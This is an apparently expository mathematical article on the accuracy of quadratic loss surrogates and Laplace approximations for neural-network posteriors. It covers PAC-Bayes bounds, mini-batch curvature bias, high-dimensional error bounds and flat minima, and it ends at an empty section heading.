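The first term reaches 2 at t = 200. The second adds a well at the centre that is 0.01 deep and a few units wide, too small to see on a plot that is 2 high and 400 wide. The plot therefore looks like a parabola with a curvature of 0.0001. But the second derivative at t = 0 is 0.0101, about 100 times larger, so the quadratic surrogate predicts a rise of 202 at t = 200, whereas the true rise is 2.01. Ma and colleagues saw a similar well in VGG11, though theirs was large enough to show up when they changed the scale of the plot.

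A slice of the loss can also look quadratic when its second derivative at the minimum is zero. The function |t|³ has this property, yet the best-fitting parabola over any range centred on the minimum accounts for 97% of the function's variation. Cubic growth is plausible in the outer parts of Pitas's plots. The proofs in the thesis assume ReLU units, and the networks have three layers of weights. Far from the trained weights, the displacement tv makes up most of every layer, so the outputs grow roughly as |t|³. The cross-entropy of a misclassified example grows in proportion to the outputs, so the mean loss eventually grows roughly as |t|³ too. At t = 200, the displacement would be about seven times as long as the initial weight vector of the MNIST network.

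A parabola fitted to the slices can still be used to estimate the expected rise in loss under an isotropic q. If random slices reach a height of ½cr² at q's shell radius r, the expected rise is also about ½cr², whatever the Hessian is. But the fitted c applies only to that radius, and it is an average over all directions. Choosing a different variance for each weight requires a separate curvature for each. Pitas took these curvatures from derivatives at the trained weights, and the slices were not a test of those derivatives.

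### From the surrogate to the bounds

In terms of the prior variance λ, the optimal covariance given earlier is β(H + (β/λ)I)⁻¹. For a diagonal H, a weight with curvature h therefore receives the variance

λ / (1 + λh/β).

With β = λ = 0.01, values within the ranges that Pitas searched for MNIST, a weight with zero curvature keeps the prior's variance of 0.01. A weight with a curvature of 1 gets a variance of 0.005, and one with a curvature of 100 gets 0.0001. Samples from this q vary mostly in the flat weights, so isotropic slices no longer show the loss in the directions where the samples vary most.

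Pitas also replaced the Hessian with an estimate. For each training example, the procedure draws a label from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and squares each entry. With the cross-entropy loss, averaging these squares over many drawn labels gives the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Drawing only one label per example makes the estimate of the diagonal noisy, and the method omits the off-diagonal entries.

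On MNIST, the resulting bounds were 5 to 10% better than those from variational inference, which fits the variances by gradient descent on the sampled loss. Optimising the prior's variances as well improved the bounds by another 5 to 10% but made them invalid, because the prior may not depend on the training data. Allowing correlations among the weights that feed the same unit improved on even these invalid bounds, by 8.2%, 7.5% and 4.4% for ten, five and two classes, at low to medium training error. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous, meaning no better than the error rate of random guessing. The choice of prior mean had a larger effect on MNIST than any of these refinements. Centring the prior on the network's random initial weights instead of zero tightened the bounds considerably, even with an isotropic q.

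An inaccurate surrogate would not make the bounds false, because Pitas used it only to choose q and evaluated the bounds by sampling. However, with m sampled networks, a guarantee at 95% confidence requires adding √(ln 40/m) to the measured error rate to allow for sampling error. This allowance is 0.06 for m = 1,000 and 0.19 for m = 100. The runs with the covariance computed from the Hessian used only 100 samples, and Pitas leaves the allowance out of the plotted complexity. Pitas regards it as a technicality, because in the isotropic runs the estimates hardly differed between 10 samples and 1,000. That is reasonable for the estimates, but a formal guarantee would be looser than the plots show.

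The improvement over variational inference is little evidence that the surrogate predicts the loss accurately. Multiplying both H and β by the same number leaves the covariance β(H + (β/λ)I)⁻¹ unchanged. Pitas searched over β, so with a wide enough search, a curvature estimate 100 times too large would have produced the same set of Gaussians. The bounds therefore depend on the relative curvatures of the weights, not on whether ½ tr(HΣ) is the right size. Variational inference also uses the true loss and the same family of Gaussians, so it should match or beat the surrogate if its optimisation succeeds. Pitas attributes the poorer bounds from variational inference partly to failures of that optimisation.

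For the bounds with correlated weights, *Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Using the Loss Curvature* (Pitas, 2019) expands a squared error for each layer instead of the network's loss. This error is the squared change in the inputs to a layer's units when only that layer's weights change. It is exactly quadratic in those weights, because the inputs are linear in them. In the thesis, Pitas nevertheless calls it a strong assumption that these errors are nearly quadratic, and concedes that the slices of the cross-entropy do not directly support it. The looseness comes from the next step in the derivation, which bounds the error at the network's output by a sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by norms of the later layers that Pitas treats as constants.

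### A more demanding check

Slices can provide a real test of the surrogate if we compare them with predictions made in advance. A suitable procedure has six steps.

1. **Draw directions from the distribution in question.** For a chosen Gaussian, draw δ from N(0, Σ). For the Laplace approximation, draw it from N(0, (nH + γI)⁻¹). Keep the length of each draw and plot L(θ* + tδ), so that t = 1 is the sample itself. With this scaling there is no separate radius to calculate and no ambiguity about normalisation.

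2. **Go past the typical distance, and also stay well inside it.** A range of t from −2 to 2 shows whether the agreement at t = 1 is about to break down. Values such as 0.1 and 0.03 show whether the curvature is right. Much smaller values are rarely useful, because the quadratic rise at t = 0.001 is a millionth of the rise at t = 1, and single-precision arithmetic carries only about seven digits.

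3. **Separate the even and odd parts of each slice.** They are

   even(t) = ½[L(θ* + tδ) + L(θ* − tδ)] − L(θ*)

   odd(t) = ½[L(θ* + tδ) − L(θ* − tδ)]

The even part contains the quadratic and quartic terms, and the odd part contains the gradient and the cubic term. Only the even part affects the expected loss under a centred Gaussian, but both affect the exact posterior.

4. **Compare the even part with a computed curvature.** Automatic differentiation gives the product Hδ for a few times the cost of a gradient, without forming H. The ratio of even(t) to ½t²δᵀHδ should be close to 1 at every t. If it is close to 1 only at small t, higher-order terms are responsible. If it is wrong even at small t, the likely causes are a poor curvature estimate, a nearby kink or rounding error.

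5. **Compare the average with the trace formula.** Average even(1) over the draws and set the result beside ½ tr(HΣ). It is more precise to average the difference between even(1) and ½δᵀHδ draw by draw, because much of the random variation cancels. Repeating the comparison at several values of t guards against a chance match at one noise level, of the kind seen in the measurements by Ju and colleagues.

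6. **Bound the share of directions that pass.** Decide in advance what counts as passing, for instance a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 for all t up to 1, and count the draws that meet the criterion. The Clopper-Pearson method turns this count into a lower confidence limit for the share of all directions that would pass.

The worked examples show what steps 3 and 4 can detect. For the slice with the hidden well, the plot looks like a perfect parabola, but the ratio in step 4 is 0.998 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.01 at a distance of 200. For the earlier one-weight loss ½x² + 0.4x³ + 0.1x⁴, the even part at x = 0.5 is 0.131 and the surrogate gives 0.125, an error of 5%, which supports using the surrogate for the expected loss. The odd part is 0.050. With 20 training examples and a flat prior, the true posterior density, measured relative to its value at x = 0, is 0.32 times the Laplace density at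 x = 0.5 and 2.4 times at x = −0.5, so the same slice counts against using the surrogate for the posterior.

If all K draws pass, the confidence limit in the last step is α^(1/K), meaning that at least this share of directions would pass, with confidence 1 − α. Pitas's slices of each network could supply at most four successes out of four, which would show with 95% confidence only that at least 47% of directions pass. Showing that at least 90% pass with 99% confidence takes 44 draws that all pass, and showing that at least 99% pass with 95% confidence takes 299.

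This limit does not measure how badly the remaining directions fail, and a few very large losses can dominate an average, so the procedure needs both of its last two steps. The results of both steps apply only to the distribution that supplied the draws. A high pass rate among isotropic directions gives no information about a posterior that favours flat directions.

Much of this would have taken little extra work in Pitas's experiments, which already sampled 100 networks for each covariance computed from the Hessian to count classification errors. Recording their mean cross-entropy as well would have given a direct measurement to compare with ½ tr(HΣ).

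### Curvature from a mini-batch

The comparison with a computed curvature is fair only if the curvature and the loss are computed on the same examples. For large networks, researchers often estimate the Hessian on a mini-batch, a small random subset of the training data. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, showed that mini-batch estimates can exaggerate the largest curvatures by about a factor of ten.

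They trained a convolutional network, All-CNN-C, on CIFAR-100. On a mini-batch of 512 images, they computed the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a term for weight decay, and found the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They then measured the curvature along each eigenvector on the same batch, on every other batch and on the whole training set. Curvature on the original batch was roughly ten times that on the whole training set, while curvature on the other batches was close to the whole-set value. This overestimate also appeared with the full Hessian. It was smaller with batches of 2,048 images and larger in deeper and wider networks.

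The cause is a selection effect. Let u be the sharpest eigenvector of one batch, and let the Hessian of another batch have eigenvalues h̃_p and eigenvectors ũ_p. The second batch's curvature along u is

∑ h̃_p (uᵀũ_p)²

The squared products add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the second batch's eigenvalues. It equals the largest of them only if u is also the sharpest direction for the second batch. Tatzel and colleagues found that different batches had very similar eigenvalues, but each eigenvector of one batch overlapped with several of another. Some of the weight therefore fell on flatter directions. The bias is reversed at the flat end of the spectrum, where a direction that looks exceptionally flat on one batch is usually more curved on the others.

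The mini-batch Hessian's curvature is correct on average along any direction that does not depend on the batch, such as an isotropic one, and so is its trace. But if we drew slices along the sharpest eigenvectors of a batch of 512 and plotted the loss on the full training set, the curves would be about ten times flatter than the predicted parabolas, even if the loss were exactly quadratic. We could easily mistake that gap for an effect of higher-order terms.

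For a Laplace approximation, the bias distorts the covariance and also makes the distortion harder to notice. Let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians of two independently drawn batches, with no negative eigenvalues, and let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariances (nH₁ + γI)⁻¹ and (nH₂ + γI)⁻¹. Higher curvature means lower variance, and a short calculation gives

tr[(H₁ − H₂)(Σ₁ − Σ₂)] ≤ 0

Averaged over both batches, tr(H₁Σ₁) is no larger than tr(H₂Σ₁). The average of tr(H₂Σ₁) equals that of tr(HΣ₁), where H is the full Hessian, because the second batch is independent of Σ₁. Using the same batch for both the covariance and the curvature therefore gives a predicted rise in loss that is, on average, too small or at best correct.

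The effect can be large. In an example with two weights, n = 100 and γ = 10, the loss on one half of the training data has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0 along the second. The other half has the reverse, so the full loss has curvature 5 along both. The Laplace approximation from the first half has variances of 0.001 and 0.1. Under this Gaussian, the surrogate predicts an expected rise in loss of 0.005 on the same half. The expected rise on the full data is 0.25, about 50 times larger, and almost all of it comes from the second weight, along which the loss on the first half is flat. Comparing traces would not reveal the problem, because the trace of the Hessian is 10 for each half and for the full data.

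Tatzel and colleagues propose taking the directions from one batch and the curvatures along them from another. They tested this on All-CNN-C trained on CIFAR-10, using K-FAC, a standard approximation that keeps only the curvature within each layer and writes it as a product of two smaller matrices. With a single batch, the Laplace approximation's predictions deteriorated sharply when the prior precision was low, since the prior then did little to limit the variances. With two batches of half the size, which took about the same total computation, the results closely matched those of the Laplace approximation computed on all 40,000 training images, over the whole range of prior precisions from 0.0001 to 10. Tatzel and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of whether the full-data approximation matches the loss.

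### Which loss the slice shows

The shape of a slice also depends on the quantity plotted. Researchers often care more about a language model's benchmark scores than its training loss, and the two can have very different shapes around the same weights.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted benchmark scores for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a score is one minus an average 0-1 loss. Along a random Gaussian direction, the scores stayed practically constant out to some distance and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Larger models had larger basins, and the curve for a model with half a billion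 weights was still smooth.

Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, as expected from the averaging described earlier. Chen and colleagues also used the Clopper-Pearson method to show, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score on the benchmark of harmful requests unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. With 7 billion weights, that is a displacement of length about 840.

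They then used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction, with displacements of the same length as the random ones. Along this direction, the model had lost every ability at the smallest step they plotted. The changes made by fine-tuning generally fell between these extremes. Further training on data similar to the original gave a slice much like a random one, while ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's refusals but left its other scores intact. A random slice of a benchmark score can therefore miss damaging directions, just as a random slice of the loss can.

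The basins appear when each answer counts only as right or wrong, so they are not evidence that the quadratic surrogate fails for the training loss. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, the curves were smooth, with no flat floor followed by a cliff. Inside the basins, the models often worded their answers differently while still reaching the correct result, so the output probabilities changed while the score stayed the same.

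A Taylor expansion of a 0-1 loss is useless at any order. A small enough change in the weights almost never changes which answers are correct, so every derivative is zero wherever it exists. The quadratic surrogate therefore predicts that the score never changes, which holds only inside the basin.

Noise in the weights can affect the error rate and the cross-entropy very differently. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model favours the correct one by a margin of 4, measured as in the earlier example of confident predictions. If the noise gives this margin a standard deviation of 1, the model answers wrongly in only 0.003% of draws, but the expected cross-entropy rises from 0.018 to 0.029, an increase of about 60%. If the noise is four times as strong, the error rate is 16% and the expected cross-entropy is 0.43. Plotted against the strength of the noise, the error rate would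 stay almost flat at first and then climb steeply, while the cross-entropy would rise from the start.

The exact posterior depends on the log-probabilities, so a flat benchmark score does not show where the posterior's mass lies. In this example, the weaker noise raises the cross-entropy by 0.011 per question. If the training data were a million such questions, a displacement with that average effect would reduce the likelihood by a factor of about e^11,000, while the share of correct answers would fall by only 0.003 percentage points.

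## The exact posterior: how many parameters the data can support

Surrogate errors that cancel in an expected loss can still distort the approximation of the exact posterior p. When p has a single highest point and a full-rank Hessian there, the accuracy of its Laplace approximation depends mainly on how the number of weights d compares with the square root of the number of examples n. Minima with flat directions need a different theory.

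### Total variation distance

Most of these results measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.04, every probability computed from the Laplace approximation is within 4 percentage points of its exact value, and the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 is within 0.04 of its exact value.

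For the one-weight classifier with 20 training examples, the distance is 0.038. The error is largest for the event that w exceeds 1.48, which has probability 26.7% under the exact posterior and 22.9% under the Laplace approximation.

A small total variation distance does not guarantee an accurate mean. If we move a thousandth of a distribution's mass 10,000 units to the right, the distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.001, but the means differ by 10. *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) therefore bounds the errors in the mean and the covariance separately, since users report those most often.

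### How the cubic term moves the mean

The cubic term, which drops out of the expected loss under a centred Gaussian, sits inside an exponential in the exact posterior, where it makes one side of the minimum more probable than the other. Let Σ = (nH + γI)⁻¹ be the covariance of the Laplace approximation q, and let L_ijk be the third derivatives of the loss at θ*. Expanding the exponential to first order gives

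p(θ* + δ) ≈ q(θ* + δ) · (1 + S(δ)), with S(δ) = −(n/6) ∑ L_ijk δ_i δ_j δ_k

S changes sign with δ, so it leaves the total probability at 1 and only shifts mass from one side to the other. To find the posterior mean we average δ · (1 + S(δ)). The product of δ and S is even, so its average does not vanish. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, gives the result for any number of weights:

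mean of p − θ* ≈ −½ Σt, with t_i = n ∑_jk L_ijk Σ_jk

The vector t is n times the gradient of tr(∇²L(θ)Σ) at θ* with Σ held fixed. The mean therefore moves toward weights where the loss is less curved.

For one weight with L = ½hx² + cx³ and a flat prior, Σ is 1/(nh) and the third derivative is 6c. This makes t = 6c/h, and the mean moves by

−½ · (1/(nh)) · (6c/h) = −3c/(nh²)

If c is positive, the loss rises more slowly on the left, so the mean moves left. The posterior's standard deviation is about 1/√(nh), so the shift measured in standard deviations is 3c/(h^(3/2) √n), which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

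A pure cubic falls without limit on one side, so a normalisable posterior needs higher-order terms in the loss, and these also affect the mean. For the earlier loss ½x² + 0.4x³ + 0.1x⁴ with n = 20, the formula gives a shift of −0.060, and numerical integration gives −0.083. For the one-weight classifier, the formula gives 0.067 and the exact shift is 0.070.

### Why the error grows as d/√n

Katsevich first split the total variation distance into a leading term and a remainder in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023). The leading term, half the average of |S| under the Laplace approximation, is at most c₃d/√n, where c₃ measures the size of the third derivatives relative to the curvature. Apart from an exponentially small part, the remainder is at most a constant times (c₃² + c₄)d²/n, where c₄ is the same measure for the fourth derivatives. For the one-weight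 classifier, the leading term accounts for 0.034 of the total distance of 0.038.

Earlier proofs needed n to be much larger than d³ because they allowed for the worst-case size of the cubic term. If we rescale the weights so that the Laplace approximation has unit variance in every direction, a typical sample has length √d. For a vector of that length, the cubic term can be as large as d^(3/2)/√n if the vector points in the worst direction, but samples from a Gaussian rarely point that way. Katsevich calculated the mean square of the cubic term exactly and found that its typical size is at most of order d/√n.

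Katsevich showed that this bound cannot be improved in general by studying logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The analysis used Gaussian inputs and the log-likelihood averaged over all possible data sets. When d²/n is below a certain constant, the leading term of the error lies between two fixed multiples of d/√n, and the remainder is at most of order d²/n. The Laplace approximation is therefore inaccurate in total variation unless n is much larger than d². In simulations with finite samples, the leading term scaled the same way.

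The factor d comes from the formula for the mean. Let β be the vector of true coefficients, with length 1. Each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to β adds the same small amount to the shift, always outward along β. For this model, the formula gives a total shift of about 0.4d/√n posterior standard deviations. With 100 coefficients, that is 0.13 standard deviations for 100,000 examples and 0.4 for 10,000.

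Some models need even more data. For a model that estimates the probabilities of d + 1 categories from counts, Katsevich proved that the error is proportional to c·d/√n, where c is at least 1 and grows as the rarest category becomes rarer. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) describes √n as the critical dimension for the Laplace approximation, but stresses that the critical dimension depends on the model.

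### Correcting for skew

The leading error has an explicit form, so we can correct for it. Katsevich proposes replacing q with q · (1 + S), which reduces the total variation error from order d/√n to order d²/n, up to constants that depend on the model.

For the one-weight classifier, the correction moves the estimated mean from 1.099 to 1.165, close to the exact 1.168. It is less accurate for the probability that w is negative, for which the Laplace approximation gives 1.67%, the corrected version 0.50%, and the exact posterior 0.96%. The correction overshoots because S is a cubic polynomial and becomes very large in the tails. The corrected density is negative more than 2.85 standard deviations to the left of the minimum, so one can still compute averages with it but cannot draw samples from it.

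The correction makes no difference to quantities that take the same value at δ and −δ, such as the squared distance from θ*. The leading error cancels for these, so the plain Laplace approximation already has an error of order d²/n. The same holds for the covariance. When d is small compared with √n, a Laplace approximation is therefore usually more accurate for the posterior's spread than for its centre.

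A network with a million weights has 10¹⁸ third derivatives, but correcting the mean does not require all of them. One can draw δ from the Laplace approximation, differentiate δᵀ∇²L(θ)δ with respect to θ, and average over draws to estimate t/n. The corrected mean may not be better, however. Katsevich recommends using the leading term only as a diagnostic unless one can also bound the remainder. This requires bounds on third and fourth derivatives, which are intractable for most large models.

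### Bounds that one can compute

Several earlier results also require n to be much larger than d³. Dehaene proved a bound of order d³/n on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, assuming a convex loss. Helin and Kretschmann proved a bound of order √(d³/n) on the total variation distance for inverse problems, in which one infers hidden causes from indirect measurements.

Kasprzak and colleagues were the first to reach d/√n, although their main aim was a bound that practitioners could compute. Their formulas use only the data, the model and the prior, and don't require the true parameters or any integral over the posterior. They assume that the likelihood has a unique maximum, that its third derivatives are bounded in a ball around that maximum, and that outside the ball the likelihood stays strictly below its maximum. They do not assume that the loss is convex. They computed their bounds for logistic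 regression with a heavy-tailed prior.

A neural network violates the first assumption, because swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves its outputs unchanged and so produces a second, equally good maximum. We could restrict the posterior to one of these copies, but it is harder to find a useful bound on the third derivatives over a ball in a million dimensions.

### A million weights and 50,000 examples

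With d = 10⁶ and n = 50,000, d/√n is about 4,500. A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Reducing d/√n to 0.1 would require either shrinking the network to 22 weights or increasing the number of examples to 10¹⁴.

The Laplace approximation also gives an implausible result in this case. With a flat prior its covariance is (nH)⁻¹, so under the surrogate a sample raises the mean loss by ½ tr(H(nH)⁻¹) = d/(2n) on average, which is 10 here. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so typical samples would lie far outside the region where the network still fits its training data, and the surrogate would have to be accurate there.

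More accurate expansions can narrow the gap, but only while d is smaller than n. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, expand the logarithm of the normalising constant in a series whose error after k − 1 correction terms is of order d^(k+1)/n^k. They also construct polynomial maps that turn Gaussian samples into approximate posterior samples with an error of the same order. For d = 1,000 and n = 50,000, d^(k+1)/n^k is 20 for k = 1, 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.008 for k = 3, so two correction terms could be enough if the constants are moderate. Once d is comparable to n, the posterior generally stops concentrating near the minimum, and derivatives there cannot describe it. A network with more weights than examples is beyond this threshold unless the prior adds substantial information.

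The Laplace approximation may still be accurate for some quantities in a large network. Total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event, and that event may be irrelevant to the question at hand. For example, 1,000 copies of the one-weight classifier, each with its own 20 examples, can be treated as one model with 1,000 weights. The small errors in the individual weights accumulate, and the total variation distance between the joint posterior and its Laplace approximation is above 0.95. But the error in the probability of any event that involves only one weight is still at most 3.8 percentage points.

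### A prior that reduces the effective dimension

Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, replaces the number of weights by an effective dimension, which counts each direction according to how much the data contribute to its posterior precision:

d_eff = ∑ n·h_i/(n·h_i + γ)

A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension d_eff if the data determine it much more strongly than the prior does, and almost 0 if the prior determines it much more strongly. The total variation error is of order √(d_eff³/n), whatever d is, and improves to d_eff³/n for sets symmetric about the minimum. The posterior concentrates near the minimum under the weaker condition that d_eff is much smaller than n.

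Under the Laplace approximation, the surrogate's expected rise in loss is d_eff/(2n), where d_eff is the effective dimension. The table applies both formulas to the earlier million-weight Hessian, which has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 of 0.001, with n = 50,000. It keeps the eigenvalues fixed, although in practice a stronger prior would move the minimum and change them.

| Prior precision γ | Prior standard deviation per weight | Effective dimension | Predicted rise in loss | √(d_eff³/n) |
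|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 980,000 | 9.8 | 4.3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4,985 | 0.050 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.0006 | 2.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0003 | 8.3 | 0.00008 | 0.11 |

At γ = 10,000, the value used in the earlier example, the effective dimension is a tenth of n. The posterior may concentrate near θ*, but the bound does not show that it is close to Gaussian. The bound becomes informative only in the last row.

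In that row, the prior mostly determines the posterior. Along each of the 999,990 flat directions, the posterior variance differs from the prior variance by 0.0005%. Even along the ten steepest directions, two thirds of the posterior precision comes from the prior. The posterior is nearly Gaussian mostly because the prior was Gaussian and the data hardly changed it. More generally, Spokoiny points out that in high dimensions the prior's influence does not disappear as data accumulate, so the choice of prior becomes crucial.

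A prior centred at zero with γ = 10,000,000 would also keep the whole weight vector's length to about 0.32. The MNIST network in Pitas's experiments had a third as many weights, and its weight vector would already have had a length of about 27 before training. A prior this tight is therefore plausible only if its centre is close to the trained weights, for example at the weights of a network already trained on similar data.

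The order √(d_eff³/n) also omits a constant that depends on the model. Spokoiny measures the third derivative in each direction relative to the 3/2 power of the loss's curvature, excluding the prior's contribution. For the same third derivative, this ratio is about 30 million times larger at a curvature of 0.001 than at 100. The flat directions that keep the effective dimension small can therefore make the constant very large. Spokoiny's main theorems also require a concave log-likelihood, which Spokoiny calls unrealistic for deep networks.

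*A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) eases both problems. Its bound multiplies the size of the third derivatives by an effective dimension, and both factors depend on a matrix D that sets the scale in each direction. If D² is the Hessian of the total loss nL, the effective dimension is close to Spokoiny's. Adding the prior precision to D² reduces the third-derivative factor but raises the effective dimension to d. One can choose the D that gives the smallest product.

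This bound requires n to be much larger than the square of the effective dimension instead of its cube, up to model-dependent factors. In the row with γ = 1,000,000, their version of the effective dimension is 70, and dividing it by √n gives 0.31, compared with 2.0 from the older formula. Their total variation bound does not need a convex loss, provided the posterior concentrates in the region where they control the third derivatives. For an inverse problem modelled on medical imaging, they obtained a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. The problem's convex loss and known, steadily decaying spectrum make that calculation possible.

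### The 1/n error rate and large networks

Some papers on large networks defend the Laplace approximation by citing a classical result that its relative error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Wi and Park (2026) do so in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, which is about fine-tuning language models. Their method adds small trained matrices to the weights of a pre-trained model and limits the magnitude of these matrices to reduce forgetting. To explain why large changes cause forgetting, they approximate the pre-training posterior by a Gaussian around the pre-trained weights. They cite the 1/n rate and add that the large number of training examples in deep learning makes the approximation even more accurate, but they do not mention the number of weights in this argument.

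The 1/n rate applies to the normalising constant of a posterior with a fixed number of weights, d, as n goes to infinity. When d also grows, Katsevich and Katsevich give a bound of order d²/n on the error in the constant's logarithm. RoBERTa-base, one of the models that Wi and Park fine-tune, has 125 million weights. If its pre-training data were equivalent to a billion independent examples, 1/n would be one billionth, but d²/n would be about 16 million. Restricting the posterior to the 0.3 million weights that the method trains in one of the experiments would lower d²/n to 90, which is still too large for the bound to be useful.

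Wi and Park also evaluate the quadratic at one point, the fine-tuned weights, whereas the classical 1/n rate applies to an integral over all weights. The integral becomes easier to approximate as n grows because the posterior narrows around its peak. Fine-tuning, however, moves the weights by a distance that depends on the new task, and at a fixed distance both the quadratic term and the omitted terms of the log-posterior grow in proportion to n. More pre-training data therefore doesn't make the quadratic relatively more accurate at that distance. This weakens their theoretical explanation but doesn't affect their measurements of forgetting.

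### Importance weights as a direct check

Where the bounds give no information, one can test the Laplace approximation on the quantity of interest by importance sampling. Draw N samples θ* + δ from the Laplace approximation and give each the weight

w(δ) = exp(−n · [L(θ* + δ) − second-order expansion of L at θ* + δ])

The prior appears in both distributions and cancels. The weight is 1 where the surrogate is exact, above 1 where the true loss is lower than the surrogate, and below 1 where it is higher. For any quantity, the weighted average over the samples estimates its expectation under the exact posterior, and the plain average estimates its expectation under the Laplace approximation. The difference between the two averages estimates the error that the approximation introduces into that expectation.

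The effective sample size, ESS = (∑w)²/∑w², measures how reliable the weighted average is. It equals N if all weights are equal and falls toward 1 if a single sample dominates. When N is large and the tails are well behaved, 1 − ESS/N is close to the average of S², because the weights vary mainly through the cubic term. For the one-weight classifier, that average is 0.028, so 1,000 draws are about as informative as 970 exact ones.

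This check can miss heavy tails. The cross-entropy grows only linearly far from the minimum, so the exact posterior can have heavier tails than the Gaussian the samples come from. In the one-weight classifier, a draw five standard deviations to the right would have 127 times the weight of a draw at the centre. A draw that far out occurs about once in 3.5 million, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly not include one, and the effective sample size would look healthy. This omission hardly affects averages of moderate quantities, but it can matter for rare events.

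Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, applied importance weights to a neural network with one input, two hidden tanh units and one output, which has seven weights and biases in total. They generated 100 noisy observations from a network with known weights, gave every unknown weight a Gaussian prior of variance 20, and inferred two, four or all seven of the parameters while fixing the rest at their true values. The posterior has several equivalent peaks, partly because swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the network's output, so they placed one Gaussian at each peak and sampled from the mixture.

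With 1,000 samples, 1 − ESS/N fell in proportion to 1/n in all three cases. This agrees with Katsevich's leading term, since S shrinks as 1/√n and the effective sample size depends on its square. At any n, the effective sample size was lower when more parameters were free, which Egéa and colleagues attribute to larger second and third derivatives of the network's outputs. By comparison, the effective sample size of 100,000 samples drawn from the prior approached 1 as n grew, making them nearly useless.

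In this experiment, n is the inverse of the noise level, and the number of observations stays at 100. The results therefore show that the Laplace mixture becomes accurate for a tiny neural network when the data determine every free parameter precisely. The experiment does not test networks with more weights than examples. In a simpler test problem without a network, Egéa and colleagues also increased the number of observations and found the same 1/n rate.

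Importance weighting becomes impractical as the number of network weights grows, because the small errors from each network weight multiply together. For the 1,000 copies of the one-weight classifier, the cubic terms alone would reduce the effective sample size to about one per trillion draws. Such a collapse confirms that the joint distributions differ, but it also makes the weighted average too noisy to show whether a particular prediction is wrong. If the prediction depends on only one copy, we can compute the importance weights from that copy's loss alone, and 1,000 draws again give an effective sample size of about 970.

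## Minima with flat directions

The bounds in the previous section assume that the Hessian has full rank at the minimum. Large networks generally violate this assumption because some changes to their weights leave the loss unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that, for feedforward ReLU networks, the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every weight vector that reproduces the true function. A quadratic can still describe the loss around some of these degenerate minima, depending on the shape of the set they form.

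### Where flat directions come from

Some flat directions come from the architecture. A hidden ReLU unit contributes v·ReLU(wx) to the next layer, and multiplying w by any positive number while dividing v by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged. A curve of equivalent weights therefore runs through each unit's trained weights, and each curve gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue at an exact minimum. With 1,000 hidden units in use, the Hessian has at least 1,000 zero eigenvalues.

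Redundant units add more flat directions. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several ways this happens. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every input in the data, small changes to its weights have no effect.

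A network can also have more weights than the data constrain. With one output, squared error and a perfect fit, the Hessian is the mean of the n matrices J_kᵀJ_k, each of rank one. A network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples therefore has at least 950,000 zero eigenvalues. More examples would remove many of these flat directions from the training loss, but the symmetries remain even in the population loss, the average loss over the distribution that the examples come from.

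### Valleys and crossings

The smallest two-layer linear network, with weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)², has a smooth valley of minima along the curve ab = 1. At a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 across the valley and 0 along it. If we use c = ab − 1 as the coordinate across the valley, the loss is exactly the quadratic ½c².

The valley bends, but the Laplace approximation uses straight coordinates. With n = 1,000 and a Gaussian prior centred at the trained weights with precision γ = 1, the approximation has a standard deviation of 1 along the valley's tangent. Under the surrogate, a sample raises the total loss nL by 0.5 on average. The true average under the same Gaussian is about 375, because most samples leave the valley even though the Gaussian can have the right thickness across it. The exact posterior follows the bend, and its average is about 0.5.

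If the target is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½a²b² and the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. Each line is the floor of a smooth valley except at the origin, where the Hessian is the zero matrix and no smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory of such points, uses a similar loss to show why counting non-zero eigenvalues cannot measure complexity. The count at the origin is zero, but the loss still depends on both weights.

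### Three losses at low temperature

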